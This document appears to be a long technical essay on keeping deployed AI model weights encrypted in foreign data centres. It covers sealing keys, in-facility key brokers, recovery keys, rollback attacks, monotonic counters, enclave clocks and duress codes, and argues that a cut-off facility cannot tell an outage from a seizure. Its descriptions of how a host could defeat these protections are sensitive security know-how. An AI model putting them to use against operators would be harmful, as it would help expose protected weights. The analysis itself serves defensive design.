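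*Sealing Key Derivation*, a design document from Islet, an open-source project for Arm's version of enclaves, presents the same tradeoff. Keys can depend on who made the software, so they survive updates from the same developers. A developer can instead set a flag that ties the data to one binary, but the next update will then lose access to that data. The document describes this as similar to what SGX and SEV-SNP do.

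For weights in a foreign facility, sealing the key to the exact code looks like the better choice. It requires one more exchange with the developer after each update, which is a small burden when the developer is already sending the update over the same link. The developer also has to exclude debug mode, which lets the host read a guest's memory, by making the debug setting one of the inputs to the key.

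All of these precautions concern the program. The processor derives K from a secret in the chip, a measurement or a signer, some settings and some version numbers, and a seizure changes none of them. If the developer learns that soldiers are on their way to the building and decides that nobody there may run the model any more, the processor will still compute the same K as before, because none of the inputs depends on the developer's decision.

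Even if the developer sends an update that deletes the sealed file while the link is still up, this may not withdraw the seal, because the file is on the host's disk and the host can keep a copy of it with the old program. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key has the same problem, because the old ciphertext may also survive. A developer that has sealed k to a machine should assume that the permission lasts as long as the machine does.

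The developer still has some control over how many machines can run the model. Only a machine that obtained k before the cut has a sealed copy it can open, so the host can't run the model on new servers by copying files, unless the approved program transfers k from one machine to another.

### What breaks a seal, and how people repair it

Seals break fairly often in normal operation. Updating the program breaks a seal to exact code. A firmware update can break a TPM's seal because the registers record the firmware, among other things, which is why BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, may show a recovery screen after such an update. On enclave platforms, firmware also has a security version number, and a machine with newer firmware can usually still request the key for an older version. A seal therefore usually survives a firmware upgrade but not a return to older firmware.

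Updates of this kind are routine. Intel announced new firmware for the TDX module in February 2026 (INTEL-SA-01397) and again in August (INTEL-SA-01436), and rated the severity high both times. TDX updates mostly don't affect *Loose SEAL*, because it derives its keys from the guest's measurements and leaves out the TDX firmware version. But if the security status of *Loose SEAL*'s own SGX enclave changes, a guest has to recover its data over the network.

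Replacing the processor permanently destroys the seal, because it removes u. With a separate TPM chip, replacing the motherboard can have the same effect. On TDX, a running guest that is moved to another server keeps running but can't open its old sealed file there, because, according to Intel's specification, a key request after the move doesn't return the earlier key. If the approved program seals k again after the move, the new server has its own seal.

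After a seizure, most of these causes are under the host's control. If it leaves the program and the firmware as they are, the seals will keep opening until the hardware fails. The host has no reason to install security updates, because the flaws they fix are in the protection that keeps it out. Intel's August advisory warned of possible information disclosure and escalation of privilege. A key service abroad could refuse k to machines without the new firmware, but a seal made before the fix keeps opening on a machine that never received it, which gives the host more time to try to extract the key.

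If a seal breaks while the developer and the facility are on good terms, somebody has to get the machine working again. The simplest method is to repeat the first boot: the enclave attests to the key service abroad, receives k and seals it again. This is safe, but if an update broke the seals on a thousand machines during a network outage, none of them could recover k until the connection returned.

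Operators who worry about this will want a recovery key. They generate a second wrapping key K_r, store Enc(K_r, k) beside the sealed file, and keep K_r on paper in a safe or in a password manager. If the seal breaks, an administrator types in K_r and the machine starts. BitLocker's recovery key does the same for a disk, and it is a good idea for most people, who could otherwise lose their files if the seal broke.

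The developer of a model isn't in that position. It has the weights and k at home, so it loses time but no data if a seal breaks. Keeping the recovery key K_r in the building would save that time, but it would also let a host that takes the building get the weights. A sealed file opens only inside an enclave that runs the approved program, and that program doesn't reveal k, so the host can use the sealed file to run the program but not to get k. K_r works on any computer. A host that finds it can decrypt k on a laptop and then decrypt the weights file, without the enclaves or the machines.

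The developer can keep K_r in its home country, but then the facility needs the developer's help whenever a seal breaks, and the developer might as well send k through the ordinary exchange. The developer could also restrict K_r to an attested enclave, which makes the key harder to steal. But if that enclave is in the building and works without the developer, the host can use it to repair its broken seals after the cut.

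## Running a key broker inside the facility

An enclave in the building that can repair broken seals without the developer is already a local broker. Most facilities would install one for routine operations, because it lets a site with hundreds of machines start and replace copies of the model without contacting another country each time. A fault on the line abroad then doesn't stop any of the machines.

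### How the key gets in and out

The developer provisions the broker once:

1. The facility starts the broker's program in an enclave. The developer requests an attestation report and checks that genuine hardware is running the build it expects.
2. The developer sends the weight key k through an encrypted channel that ends inside that enclave. It also sends a release policy, which lists the measurements of the programs that may have k.

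After that, each boot involves only machines in the building. A new enclave goes through the same exchange as it would with a key service abroad, except that the broker checks its report and returns k.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, built a broker of this kind that also checks the program that will use the model before it releases any decryption keys. The broker runs in its own enclave, and the user attests it before uploading a policy. When a machine boots, the broker checks the reports from the CPU and GPU. A module in the guest's kernel then hashes the program and signs the hash, and the broker compares the hash with the policy. The researchers added this step because a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act as root there. A host that seizes the building gets the administrator's account, so a broker that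 released k to the whole virtual machine might be giving it to the host. NVIDIA addresses the same problem with a policy inside the guest that limits which operations the host may request, and attestation covers that policy too.

Some brokers generate the key themselves. dstack, an open-source framework for blockchain applications, has a key service that creates a random root key inside an enclave. As Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) explain in *Dstack*, it then derives keys for each application:

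K_app = KDF(root key, app)

Here app is a hash of the application's code and configuration. A developer could use K_app as the wrapping key for k. Unlike a sealing key, K_app doesn't depend on any one processor, so every machine that passes the check can get it. Zhou and colleagues chose this design to resist censorship, meaning that no single party should be able to cut people off from their data. In a seizure, the developer wants to cut off access, and this design makes that harder.

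According to *KMS and Key Delivery* by Phala, the company behind dstack, the key service accepts unauthenticated requests on its first start so that an administrator can create its keys and record its attestation. After that, it answers only enclaves that pass its checks. The developer should verify the service once it is set up, before encrypting any weights with its keys.

### Where the broker keeps the key

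A broker can keep k in an enclave's memory alone, in an enclave's memory with a sealed copy on disk, in a hardware security module, or in a cloud provider's regional key service. The choice determines what happens when the power fails.

Contrast, made by the German company Edgeless Systems, runs Kubernetes programs in enclaves. Its key broker, the Coordinator, generates a random seed at setup and keeps it only in memory. The Coordinator derives a secret for each program from the seed, and a developer could use that secret to protect k. According to Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator*, a restarted Coordinator doesn't have the seed and rejects programs until it gets the seed back. In the default installation, which has a single Coordinator, a person has to supply the seed after every restart, including restarts for routine maintenance. If only the developer can supply it, a single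 restart after the cut prevents all further boots.

C8s, a similar system from Confidential.ai, also has a broker that keeps its own signing key only in memory, but this broker doesn't store weight keys. By default, the customer runs a separate deposit service that holds the weight key (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, *C8s*, 2026). The broker forwards each attestation report to this service, which checks the report again and encrypts the key for the new enclave, so the broker handles only ciphertext. If the customer can't run such a service, the broker instead fetches the key from the customer's existing key store and passes it on, which leaves the key briefly readable in the broker's protected memory. C8s works as a local broker if the deposit service or key store is also in the building, but behaves like per-boot release if it is in the developer's home country.

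MarbleRun, another Edgeless product, adds a sealed copy of the key that encrypts its Coordinator's state. The Coordinator uses SGX to seal this 16-byte key to disk, so it can recover from a restart by itself, according to Edgeless Systems. The sealing key depends on the program's signer and product rather than its exact code, so the developer also has to trust whoever signs the Coordinator's releases. A host can power the whole building off and on again, and the Coordinator will resume as long as it runs on its original processor.

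On Google's cloud, dstack's key service stores its root keys on an encrypted disk and seals the disk key to a virtual TPM. These keys also survive a restart, but a cloud provider normally runs the virtual TPM in its own software, so a host that controlled the provider's systems might be able to bypass the seal.

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and can use them without revealing them. It keeps its keys through a power failure and resists physical attack better than a server does. But an ordinary HSM checks the caller's credentials rather than its code, and a host that seizes the building may get those credentials too. Microsoft's HSM service can also check attestation. The example policy in Edgeless Systems' *Setting up Azure Managed HSM for MarbleRun* releases a key only to a Coordinator with a particular signer and a high enough version number.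 The policy is for Microsoft's UK South region and relies on the attestation service for that region, so if Britain seized the facility, both the key and the service used to check requests for it would be in Britain.

A local broker that runs outside an enclave is much weaker than any of these. Red Hat describes Trustee as software for "a trusted side", and after a seizure the building no longer has one. Red Hat's own build of Trustee can keep its secrets in HashiCorp Vault, a common store for passwords and keys. Vault needs a root key to start. According to HashiCorp, an unlocked Vault server stays unlocked until someone locks it, the server restarts or its storage fails beyond recovery. Administrators then have to enter enough shares of the key again, unless they have set Vault to unlock automatically. If Trustee and Vault run on ordinary servers, the host can try to read k from their memory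 while they are running. If it succeeds, it can decrypt the weights.

### Key services in the host country and outside it

A cloud provider's key service in the host country acts as a local broker operated by the provider. The enclave attests to the service, which releases k without the developer having to respond to a request.

Amazon's key service can do this for its Nitro Enclaves, and the security company Trail of Bits has published a checklist for using it safely in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026). The checklist recommends that every request include a parameter called Recipient, which attaches the enclave's attestation. Without it, a caller with sufficient permissions gets the key in plain form. The developer should also write the key's full identifier into the enclave's program, because an attacker who controls the program's inputs could otherwise direct it to a different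 key. These precautions stop the host from reading k, but the host can still boot the approved program.

The provider's headquarters could still order the regional service to disable the key, but after a seizure it might not be able to reach the servers, and the people running them might not obey. Amazon advertises its European Sovereign Cloud as able to keep operating when cut off from the rest of the world, and a service that can do that can also keep releasing keys.

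A developer can accidentally create a local broker while planning for disasters. Amazon lets customers copy the same key material to several regions, which HashiCorp presents as a way to reduce delays and recover if one region fails. If one of those regions is in the host country, the copy there can decrypt the wrapped weight key w without the others.

An external key manager keeps the wrapping key K outside the provider's cloud. When a program needs k, the provider's key service forwards the request to a key manager that the customer controls, possibly in another country. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Google never stores or caches the external key and contacts the outside manager for each request. Amazon's version also leaves the external key with the customer's manager. After the cut, nobody in the host country can unwrap k with K.

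But the ban on caching covers K and not k. When an Amazon server attaches an encrypted disk, for example, it obtains the disk's data key once and keeps it in protected hardware until it detaches the disk. Amazon also offers software that lets applications cache data keys, and the customer sets limits on the keys' age and number of uses. To make an external key manager work like per-boot release, the developer has to make sure no service in the building saves k for the next boot.

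### A broker that outlives its machines

If one broker serves the whole building, its failure stops every boot, so operators run several. This gives a restarted broker a second way to recover, because a working broker can give it the key.

The exchange resembles the release of k to a model's enclave. In C8s, an existing broker compares the measurement in the new broker's report with its own and, if they match, encrypts its signing key for the new broker. Asad and colleagues run two brokers, both active. Each can answer requests independently, so they don't need a protocol for reaching agreement. Contrast shares its seed in much the same way. A restarted Coordinator gets the addresses of working Coordinators from Kubernetes, contacts one directly, attests to it and receives the seed. Edgeless Systems recommends at least three Coordinators for this.

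Suppose brokers A and B both hold k on the day of the cut. Three months later A's power supply fails, and the host starts broker C on another server. B checks C and gives it k. When B fails the following year, C does the same for D. D can then release k as A did, even though neither original machine is still running. The host must keep at least one broker running at all times, which a few backup batteries would make fairly easy. Zhou and colleagues count this as an advantage of dstack's simplest design, in which the service can recover the root key as long as one node still works.

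The developer can limit which machines join. According to Phala, dstack's release rules can list individual device identifiers or allow any device. If the list also applies to new brokers, the host can't extend the chain to servers it buys after the cut. A rule that checks only the measurement would accept any genuine server of the right type running the same program.

Copying the key also gives an attacker more targets. Each broker holds the secret for the whole facility, so a host that breaks into any one of them gets everything. Zhou and colleagues describe an alternative that splits the root key among several nodes, so that breaking into a few of them reveals nothing. A given version of dstack may neither copy nor split the key. Phala's documentation for a test version of dstack's cloud edition lists copying between nodes as planned, and warns that a compromise of that version's single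 key service would put all keys at risk. C8s excludes physical attacks on the chips from its threat model on the assumption that the company housing the servers won't attempt them, but after a seizure the host is in that company's place.

If every broker loses power at once, a key held only in memory is lost. In C8s, the operator must then attest a new broker, which generates a new signing key. The outage can also affect running copies of the model. Programs in a C8s cluster need certificates from the broker to communicate with each other, and these last only hours, so a copy could lose its connections the same day even if its weights are still in memory.

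MarbleRun's paid edition survives this kind of failure because each Coordinator also seals the shared key to its own processor. Edgeless Systems says a person has to step in only if all the Coordinators stop together and all their replacements start on different machines. If the host gets one old server working after a complete power failure, that server can open the saved state and then supply the others.

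The remaining route is a recovery key. Contrast's recovery key is a private key that decrypts a saved copy of the seed, and the person who holds it is called the seed share owner. That person can restore a Coordinator, but Edgeless Systems warns that they can also derive the programs' secrets and decrypt their data. Leaving this private key in the facility is therefore as risky as leaving a sealed machine's recovery key there. In an early version, described in Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery*, the setup command generated the private key if the user didn't provide one and saved it in the user's current folder. The key could easily have ended up on the laptop of whoever installed the system.

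MarbleRun can require several people to recover its Coordinator. In Edgeless Systems' *Recovering the Coordinator*, Alice and Bob each decrypt a recovery secret and upload it, and the Coordinator resumes after the second upload. The computers that hold their private keys can stay offline. An assistant can copy the Coordinator's public key to an isolated computer, where Alice encrypts her secret for that Coordinator, and then carry the result back. This manual recovery also works after the cut if the people with the keys are in the host country.

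The host may also back up the Coordinator's saved state while the Coordinator is running. Edgeless Systems' *Backing up and restoring MarbleRun state* says that restoring a backup includes recovering the Coordinator, so the recovery keys must already exist. The host can always start a MarbleRun Coordinator afresh with new settings, but this overwrites the old state, including the secrets the host wanted.

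### What the broker still needs from outside

A local broker doesn't need the developer to approve a boot, but it may need the chip makers' services. The verifier that Schambach and colleagues describe uses an Intel service to check a TDX report. Like a key service abroad, it also depends on NVIDIA for the GPU's certificate status and reference values. The cut separates the facility from the developer but not necessarily from Intel or NVIDIA, so these checks continue as before if the host still has internet access and the chip makers keep serving it.

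Whether a key broker can work in a completely isolated building depends on the hardware. Checking a signature is only arithmetic, so a broker can do it offline if it already has the certificates. According to Red Hat's June 2026 description, Trustee can verify AMD SEV-SNP attestation with no outside connection but relies on NVIDIA's remote service for the GPUs. A broker set up this way could approve an AMD server but not the GPUs inside it. If the policy requires both, the boot would stop without any action by the developer.

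A facility can store copies of the lists that verification needs, and Intel provides a caching server for its own. These copies expire, typically about 30 days after issue for Intel's list of acceptable firmware. Intel's verification software reports when a copy has expired and lets the program that called it decide whether to continue. A broker that rejects expired copies will then refuse every boot. If it accepts them, boots can continue, but the checks won't account for flaws that Intel finds later.

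A developer could use the strict setting to stop a seized facility only if the host couldn't get a newer list. Intel signs the list, so the broker can accept it from anyone, and one person with a memory stick could bring it in every month. The broker also needs the correct date, which is a problem when the host controls the building's clocks.

Calimero Network, a small software project that uses dstack's key service, makes the choice between online and offline operation explicit. When a user pins a software release, Calimero's program downloads that release's attestation policy at startup and refuses to start if the download fails. For isolated sites, an administrator can set one variable to make the program use a local policy instead. This is convenient for an honest administrator, but a program approved to handle model weights should have the choice fixed in its measured settings, or the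 host could change it.

### Who can change the policy after the cut

After the connection to the facility is cut, the developer can't send the broker a new policy. Someone in the building might be able to send one if the broker accepts their signature or password.

In C8s, the cluster's operator signs the list of approved measurements, and each broker checks the signature before accepting an update. If the signing key is stored in the facility, a host that finds it can add its own program to the list. If the developer keeps the only copy elsewhere, nobody can change the list once the facility is cut off from the developer. This stops the host from adding a program that would reveal k, but it also stops the developer from removing the program that runs the model.

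Trustee gives its administrators more control, letting them upload the policies for both verifying reports and releasing keys. Red Hat also supplies a development profile that allows all requests for secrets. A host with administrator access to a local Trustee could probably switch to that profile and obtain k with a program of its own. To prevent this, the developer would have to run Trustee in an enclave whose measurement includes the policy, or keep the only key that can authorize changes.

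Red Hat also describes dividing the work between two Trustees. One checks the attestation report and issues a token, and the other releases the key to an enclave that presents a valid token. A developer could run the first on its own premises and put the second in the facility. New boots would then fail after the cut, once any tokens already issued had expired. But k would still be in the facility, so the arrangement is only as secure as the enclave or HSM that protects k there.

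dstack can put its release policy on a public blockchain. At every boot, the key service reads a contract on the chain to see whether it may release keys to that program on that device. No administrator can change the contract secretly, and according to Phala's *On-chain Governance Model*, a change needs several people's signatures and takes effect only after a waiting period. The developer can still publish a change after the host has cut its private links to the building, because anyone on the internet can reach the blockchain. If the key service reads the current chain, it learns that the developer has withdrawn approval, so strictly speaking the host hasn't completed the cut. If the host blocks the chain, the key service can't make its usual check.

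Two details weaken this for a developer that needs to act quickly. The waiting period that protects users from a sudden malicious update also delays an emergency withdrawal. And the key service has to get its copy of the chain through a network that the host controls. Phala's *Run a dstack-kms CVM on GCP* gives two ways to do this. The service can rely on an ordinary blockchain server, but if the host can substitute its own server, that server can keep reporting the old policy. The service can instead run a light client, a small program that checks the chain's data itself. This makes false data much harder to pass off, but the service still needs a way to recognize data that is genuine but old.

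### What vendors of disconnected models disclose

Companies already install proprietary models in buildings with no connection to the vendor. Google offers Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which has an air-gapped version with no link to Google or the internet. Google's documentation for that version describes a key management service and HSMs inside the installation, which customers use for their own data. In 2025 Google and NVIDIA announced that enclaves on Blackwell GPUs would keep customers' prompts private and protect the model from unauthorized access.

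Google doesn't appear to have disclosed whether each machine in these installations seals the key to Gemini's weights or a broker releases it, or whether the customer's administrators could restore the key after a power failure. Microsoft has run GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies since 2024 and doesn't appear to have explained how it handles the key to the model's weights either. NVIDIA's attestation guide covers only a test installation of Trustee and refers readers to the open-source project for production use, so it doesn't show where a finished commercial system keeps its keys.

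An air-gapped machine can't fetch a key from Google when it boots. If Google encrypts Gemini's weights on disk, either the installation already contains everything needed to decrypt them, or somebody has to bring the key in by hand after a restart.

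## Why a cut-off machine cannot tell an outage from a seizure

If an installation can start its model without connecting to the vendor, it can start it for whoever controls the building. A developer would prefer machines that keep booting when a cable breaks but stop booting once somebody has seized the site. Disconnected machines can't tell these cases apart, however good their enclaves and encryption are.

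### The argument in three premises

Suppose an enclave starts after the cut and tries to get the weight key k from something inside the facility, such as a sealed file or a local broker.

1. Whether the enclave gets k depends only on the code in the facility, the data stored there and local inputs. These inputs include clock readings, operators' commands and the lack of any answer from abroad.
2. The host controls the stored data and the local inputs, at least well enough to reproduce what the machines would encounter in an ordinary outage.
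3. Honest operators have nothing during an outage, such as a password or a smart card, that a host couldn't take from them or force them to use.

It follows that if honest operators can boot the model during an outage, a host can boot it after a seizure. To put this in symbols, let D(c, s, x) be the probability that code c releases k, given stored data s and inputs x. In an ordinary outage the data and inputs have some values s₀ and x₀. After a seizure, the host can choose any pair (s, x) from the set A of pairs that it is able to arrange. Premises 2 and 3 put (s₀, x₀) in A, so

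max D(c, s, x) over A ≥ D(c, s₀, x₀)

The host's chance of booting the model is therefore at least as good as the honest operators' chance. This is true for every program c, so the developer can't avoid it by writing a cleverer one. The host may not have to fake anything. If it leaves the disks, cables and daily routine as they were, the machines will start as they would if the line abroad had failed.

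Nobody seems to have published this argument for seizures. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) come closest in *ROLLBACCINE*, where they observe that a program recovering from a crash can't tell an accident from an attack in which somebody crashed the machine and restored an older copy of its disk. Extending this to seizures requires the premise about operators, which concerns people rather than machines and is the easiest of the three to doubt.

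### Restoring yesterday's file

Premise 2 still applies when an enclave encrypts and authenticates its stored data. The host can't edit the data, but it can restore an older version. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, calls this a rollback attack and assumes an adversary who can retrieve old versions of anything on the disk and reboot the machine at any moment. The old version passes every cryptographic check because the enclave wrote it.

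Take a local broker that holds k in memory and keeps a sealed copy on disk.

1. **Monday, 23:00.** The facility's backup software copies the sealed file, which contains k and the release policy.
2. **Tuesday, 15:00.** The developer learns that troops are approaching and sends a signed order to delete the key. The broker erases k from memory, overwrites the sealed file with a note that the key is gone, and returns a signed confirmation.
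3. **Tuesday, 17:00.** The host takes the building and cuts the link.
4. **Wednesday.** The host stops the broker, copies Monday's file back and starts the broker again. The broker derives the same sealing key as before, opens the file, finds k and a valid policy, and starts releasing k to enclaves.

Tuesday's confirmation to the developer was true, but it covered only the copies the broker could reach. If the host had swapped the file while the broker was running, the broker could have detected the change by comparing the disk with checksums in its memory. But as Chu and colleagues explain, crashing the enclave before the swap clears those checksums.

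Honest operators also restore old files, for instance after a bad configuration change. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* criticizes earlier defenses for treating every rollback as malicious, and proposes a framework, Rebound, that permits rollbacks a policy authorizes. A key broker using this approach would still need someone to give the authorization. If the facility's staff can approve the return of Monday's file, the host can make them do it. If only the developer can approve it, a cut-off facility with a corrupted file has to stay down.

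### Counters that only go up

A monotonic counter is a number in hardware that software can raise but never lower or reset. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes how a program uses one. Whenever the program saves its state, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the saved file. After a reboot, it compares the value in the file with the counter.

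In the example, Monday's file and the counter both read 41. When the order to delete k arrives, the broker raises the counter to 42 and writes a new file marked 42, without the key. On Wednesday the restored file reads 41 but the counter reads 42, so the broker stops. The broker also has to recognize its own counter chip, or the host could attach another one and raise that chip's counter to 41. Chu and colleagues describe this kind of detection as turning a rollback attack into a denial of service, which is what the developer wants after a seizure.

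A counter used this simply can lock out honest operators. Suppose the power fails after the broker raises the counter to 42 but before it writes the new file. The disk still holds file 41, as it would after a rollback, and Parno and colleagues point out that the program can never advance again. In *Ariadne*, Strackx and Piessens want a program either to recover its last stored state or to stop if somebody has tampered with it, but a bare counter can also make it stop after an ordinary power failure.

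Memoir, a system built by Parno and colleagues, solves this by storing a short summary of all the requests the program has received, instead of just a number. After a crash, the program accepts the older file only with the request it was handling when it crashed. The program is deterministic, so it produces the same result as before. If the request was to delete the key, the host can make the broker repeat the deletion but can't substitute another request.

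Counters are slow, and the memory behind them can wear out. The specification that Parno and colleagues worked from requires a TPM to support only one increment every five seconds. They expected a TPM's permanent memory to survive about 100,000 writes, which a program saving once a second would use up in less than 28 hours. A faster version of Memoir writes to this memory only twice per boot but needs a backup power supply. Intel offered counters to SGX enclaves on some processors, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) measured 13 increments a second with them. *CRISP* (2024) calls their performance and usage limits impractical and uses a longer-lasting counter in a flash memory chip. These limits matter little for deleting a key, which a broker may have to do only once.

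More seriously, a counter protects only the orders that arrive. If the host cuts the link at 14:59 on Tuesday, a minute before the developer sends its order, the latest file still contains k and passes the counter check. The facility is then in the same state as during an ordinary outage, so the host doesn't need an older file. The counter makes the set A smaller, but (s₀, x₀) is still in it.

### When all the replicas are in the building

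A counter normally belongs to one server. According to the 2017 paper on collective memory, an enclave can't stop on that server and resume on another with the same counter unless a trusted party helps. This is awkward for a facility whose brokers replace one another as machines fail, so researchers have spread the record over groups of machines.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and Kostiainen) has several processors assist one another. If the broker's machine restarts with an old file, enclaves on the other machines still have the number 42 in memory and can detect the rollback. The paper shows that an attacker can defeat this protection only by resetting all the participating platforms to their initial state. That is a strong guarantee in a cloud where the attacker controls a few servers, but a host that has seized the building can switch off every server in it at once.

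After a total power loss, such a service can either restart from the files on disk or refuse to start until someone outside confirms the latest state. Restarting from disk spares honest operators a long interruption, but the service will also accept Monday's files if the host has restored them on every machine. If the service requires outside confirmation, an honest facility without a link can't restart it.

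Later systems made replication easier to use but did not remove this dependence. Nimble keeps its record in a group of enclaves, and programs have to call it explicitly when something needs protection. ROLLBACCINE works below the file system and copies disk writes to other machines automatically, so programs need no changes. Chu and colleagues measured an overhead of at most 19% on most of their tests, and 208 times the performance of Nimble on write-heavy work. But they say at least one machine must still have the data.

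*Trust Management as a Service* considers ROTE's protection less robust than a counter in the platform. This seems right for a seizure, because cutting the power doesn't lower a counter stored in a chip. The developer could put a replica abroad, where the host can't reset it, but a broker that must hear from that replica before releasing k would need a link at every restart, much as an enclave does under per-boot release. If the broker could release k without an answer, the host would block the replica.

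### What time an enclave can trust

A developer might try to get around this with an expiry date. The broker would release k until the end of the month and then stop unless the developer had renewed the broker's permission. This works only if the broker has the correct date.

The older kind of enclave has no reliable clock of its own. Intel deprecated the trusted-time function for SGX in 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025). Triad is a replacement in which enclaves on several machines keep time together and sometimes consult a trusted time server. To calibrate its clock, an enclave asks the server to wait a given time before replying and counts the processor's ticks until the reply arrives. The host can't read or alter these messages, but it can delay them.

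Suppose the enclave requests one reply immediately and another after one second, and the host delays only the later reply by a tenth of a second. The enclave counts 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second. Its clock then runs slow, so a 30-day permission lasts 33 days. Triad's enclaves adopt the fastest clock in the group, so an honest machine would correct the error, but the host can slow every machine in a seized building.

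*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger protocol. Each enclave checks its clock against the time server and the other enclaves, and gives out no time if its clock fails these checks. The comparison between enclaves is meant to catch a host that slows an enclave's clock and delays the server's replies to match. This works only if the attacker controls a minority of the machines, at most f out of 2f + 1, but in a seized facility the attacker controls all of them.

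The enclaves that protect GPUs have a better clock. Bettinger and colleagues describe how guests under Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can read a tick counter that is protected even from a malicious hypervisor. If a hypervisor shifts the counter on TDX while the guest is paused, the guest gets an error when it resumes. A running copy of the model can therefore enforce a rule such as "stop 72 hours after the last renewal", even if the guest has been suspended for a week.

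A tick counter measures elapsed time, but a newly booted enclave also needs the date. It can't calculate the date from a saved timestamp because it doesn't know how long the machine was off, and the host may have restored an older timestamp. The host can also set the server's ordinary clock to any time. A TPM's clock is harder to turn back, but it stops when the chip has no power, and Bettinger and colleagues cite a finding that an attacker can misconfigure it to drift by up to 32.5%. At that rate, 30 days on the clock could last more than 44 real days.

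The enclave could ask a public time server for a signed date. If the request contains a nonce and the enclave uses its protected tick counter to reject slow replies, the host can't pass off an old date as new. The host can still block the request, and an outage of the facility's whole internet connection has the same effect, so the developer has to decide in advance what an enclave should do without a date. If the enclave refuses to boot, an honest facility can't start its machines during an outage. If it boots anyway, the host can keep it from ever detecting that its permission has expired.

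An expiry date also has no effect if something in the building can renew it. Programs in C8s must attest again whenever their short-lived certificates expire, and Asad and colleagues say C8s has no separate way to revoke a certificate early. Renewal fails if the program's measurement is no longer on the approved list, but the developer can't change that list after the cut, so a broker in the building will keep renewing certificates.

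### Sensors, smart cards and duress codes

Secure counters and clocks can limit an isolated facility to a set amount of use, such as ten more boots or thirty more days, but the limit is the same whether the honest operators or the host controls the facility. To treat the two differently, the facility needs an input that depends on who is in control.

A tamper sensor can sometimes distinguish a seizure from an outage. Some hardware security modules erase their keys when they detect drilling or an abnormal voltage. A broken cable causes neither, so premise 2 fails for a host that has to open the device. This protects k from extraction, but a host that only wants to boot the approved program can leave the casing shut. The seizure may consist of a new manager arriving with a court order. Door sensors would react to more kinds of takeover, but guards and technicians can let people in, and the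 host may be the operator who was already there.

Sensors also give false alarms. Since the developer keeps a copy of k at its own site, it can still use a sensitive sensor, as long as the facility can wait for the link to return and for the developer to resend k.

A smart card held by a member of the developer's staff is a stronger objection, because it challenges premise 3. Suppose an employee lives near the facility and must insert her card for each boot. In an outage, she drives over and inserts it. If she hears of a seizure in time, she destroys the card or takes it out of the country. The host then can't start new copies, even though honest operators could have in an outage, so the argument fails for that facility.

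This could fail if the host detains her before she hears anything, or if a court orders her to cooperate. A developer that relies on her refusal also asks her to accept a serious personal risk. The card must also approve each boot. If she uses it only to start a broker that then runs unattended, the host takes over the running broker and does not need her.

A duress code is for the case in which she can't get away. She knows two codes, one that boots the model and one that erases the key, and under threat she gives the second. This lets her signal to the machine what she knows about who is in the building, and the host can't prevent it unless it can tell which code she has given. It may be able to, since cameras could have recorded her typing the usual code, and a host that knows how the system works will expect a trick.

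The host can also copy the disk before trying her code. If the key disappears, the host restores the copy and demands the other code. So the key has to be in hardware that the host can't roll back. Each machine also needs its own pair of codes. Otherwise, the host could sacrifice one machine to find out which code is false, then use the true code on all the others.

Premise 3 can therefore fail, but only through a person whose cooperation the host can't obtain. A courier who brings a fresh authorization from abroad is a different case, because a facility that receives a message from the developer isn't fully cut off.

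### Failing closed and failing open

Without such a person, the developer has to choose one response to lost contact, whether the cause is an outage or a seizure. A design that fails closed refuses the key when the developer can't be reached, so an outage causes downtime even when nothing has been seized. If the design fails open instead, it keeps releasing the key, and a seized facility can continue to boot.

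A cut-off machine that has to fetch its key at every boot cannot decrypt the model weights the next time it boots. A machine can still decrypt them while cut off if it has a sealed key, or if it uses a local broker that has the key or can recover it by itself.

A revocation message, which is an order to delete the key or stop releasing it, does not make a fail-open design safe. After a seizure, the host controls the network that carries the order and can block it, even if the order is signed or sent repeatedly. If the host does so, the machines receive nothing and, under a fail-open design, continue operating.

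Web browsers had this problem with stolen certificates. Many checked online whether a site's certificate had been revoked but accepted it if they got no answer. An attacker who could impersonate the site could often block the check too.

A revocation message can still help if it arrives before the cut and the machines store the result where the host can't undo it. This requires the developer to recognize the threat early and act, possibly before it is sure the danger is real. But a host that plans its seizure will cut the link before giving any warning.

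Under a fail-closed design, the developer stops answering requests for the key and doesn't need to get an order through to the machine. The developer can then spend days finding out who controls the building before answering another request.

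## How much of a seized facility keeps decrypting, and for how long

Every copy of the model that loaded before the cut keeps running while the developer finds out who controls the building. How much the host gains depends on how fast it loses those copies and whether it can start new ones.

### Five designs after the cut

The table compares five designs under the same conditions: the enclave hardware works as intended, any broker runs in an enclave, nobody left a recovery key in the building, no permission expires, and the host can get from the chip makers whatever certificates and status lists a boot needs.

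| Design | After the cut alone | One machine restarts | The whole building loses power | The host moves the machines to another site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-boot release from abroad | Loaded copies run, but no new ones start | That machine can't load the model again | Every copy stops for good | Every copy stops for good, because the host has to switch the machines off |
| Broker with the key in memory only | Loaded copies run and new ones start | A model server gets k from a broker, and a broker gets it from another broker | Every copy stops for good | The model runs at the new site only if one broker stays powered throughout |
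| Broker with a sealed copy | Loaded copies run and new ones start | As above, and a lone broker can also recover by itself | Boots resume once one of the old broker machines starts | The model runs if an old broker machine and its disk come too |
| Regional key service or hardware security module | Loaded copies run, and new ones start while the service or module answers | The machine gets k again | Boots resume once the service or module is available | The model runs wherever the machines can reach the service, or if the host takes the module along |
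| Keys sealed on each machine | Loaded copies run, and any machine with a sealed key can start new ones | The machine unseals k itself | Every machine can boot again | Every machine can boot again, at any site |

The host would notice little difference between these designs on the first day. Under per-boot release, it starts losing capacity at the first restart, while the other four designs let it replace lost capacity. If an order to delete the key arrives before the cut, it can change the outcome for the last three designs, but only if the host can't undo the deletion by rollback.

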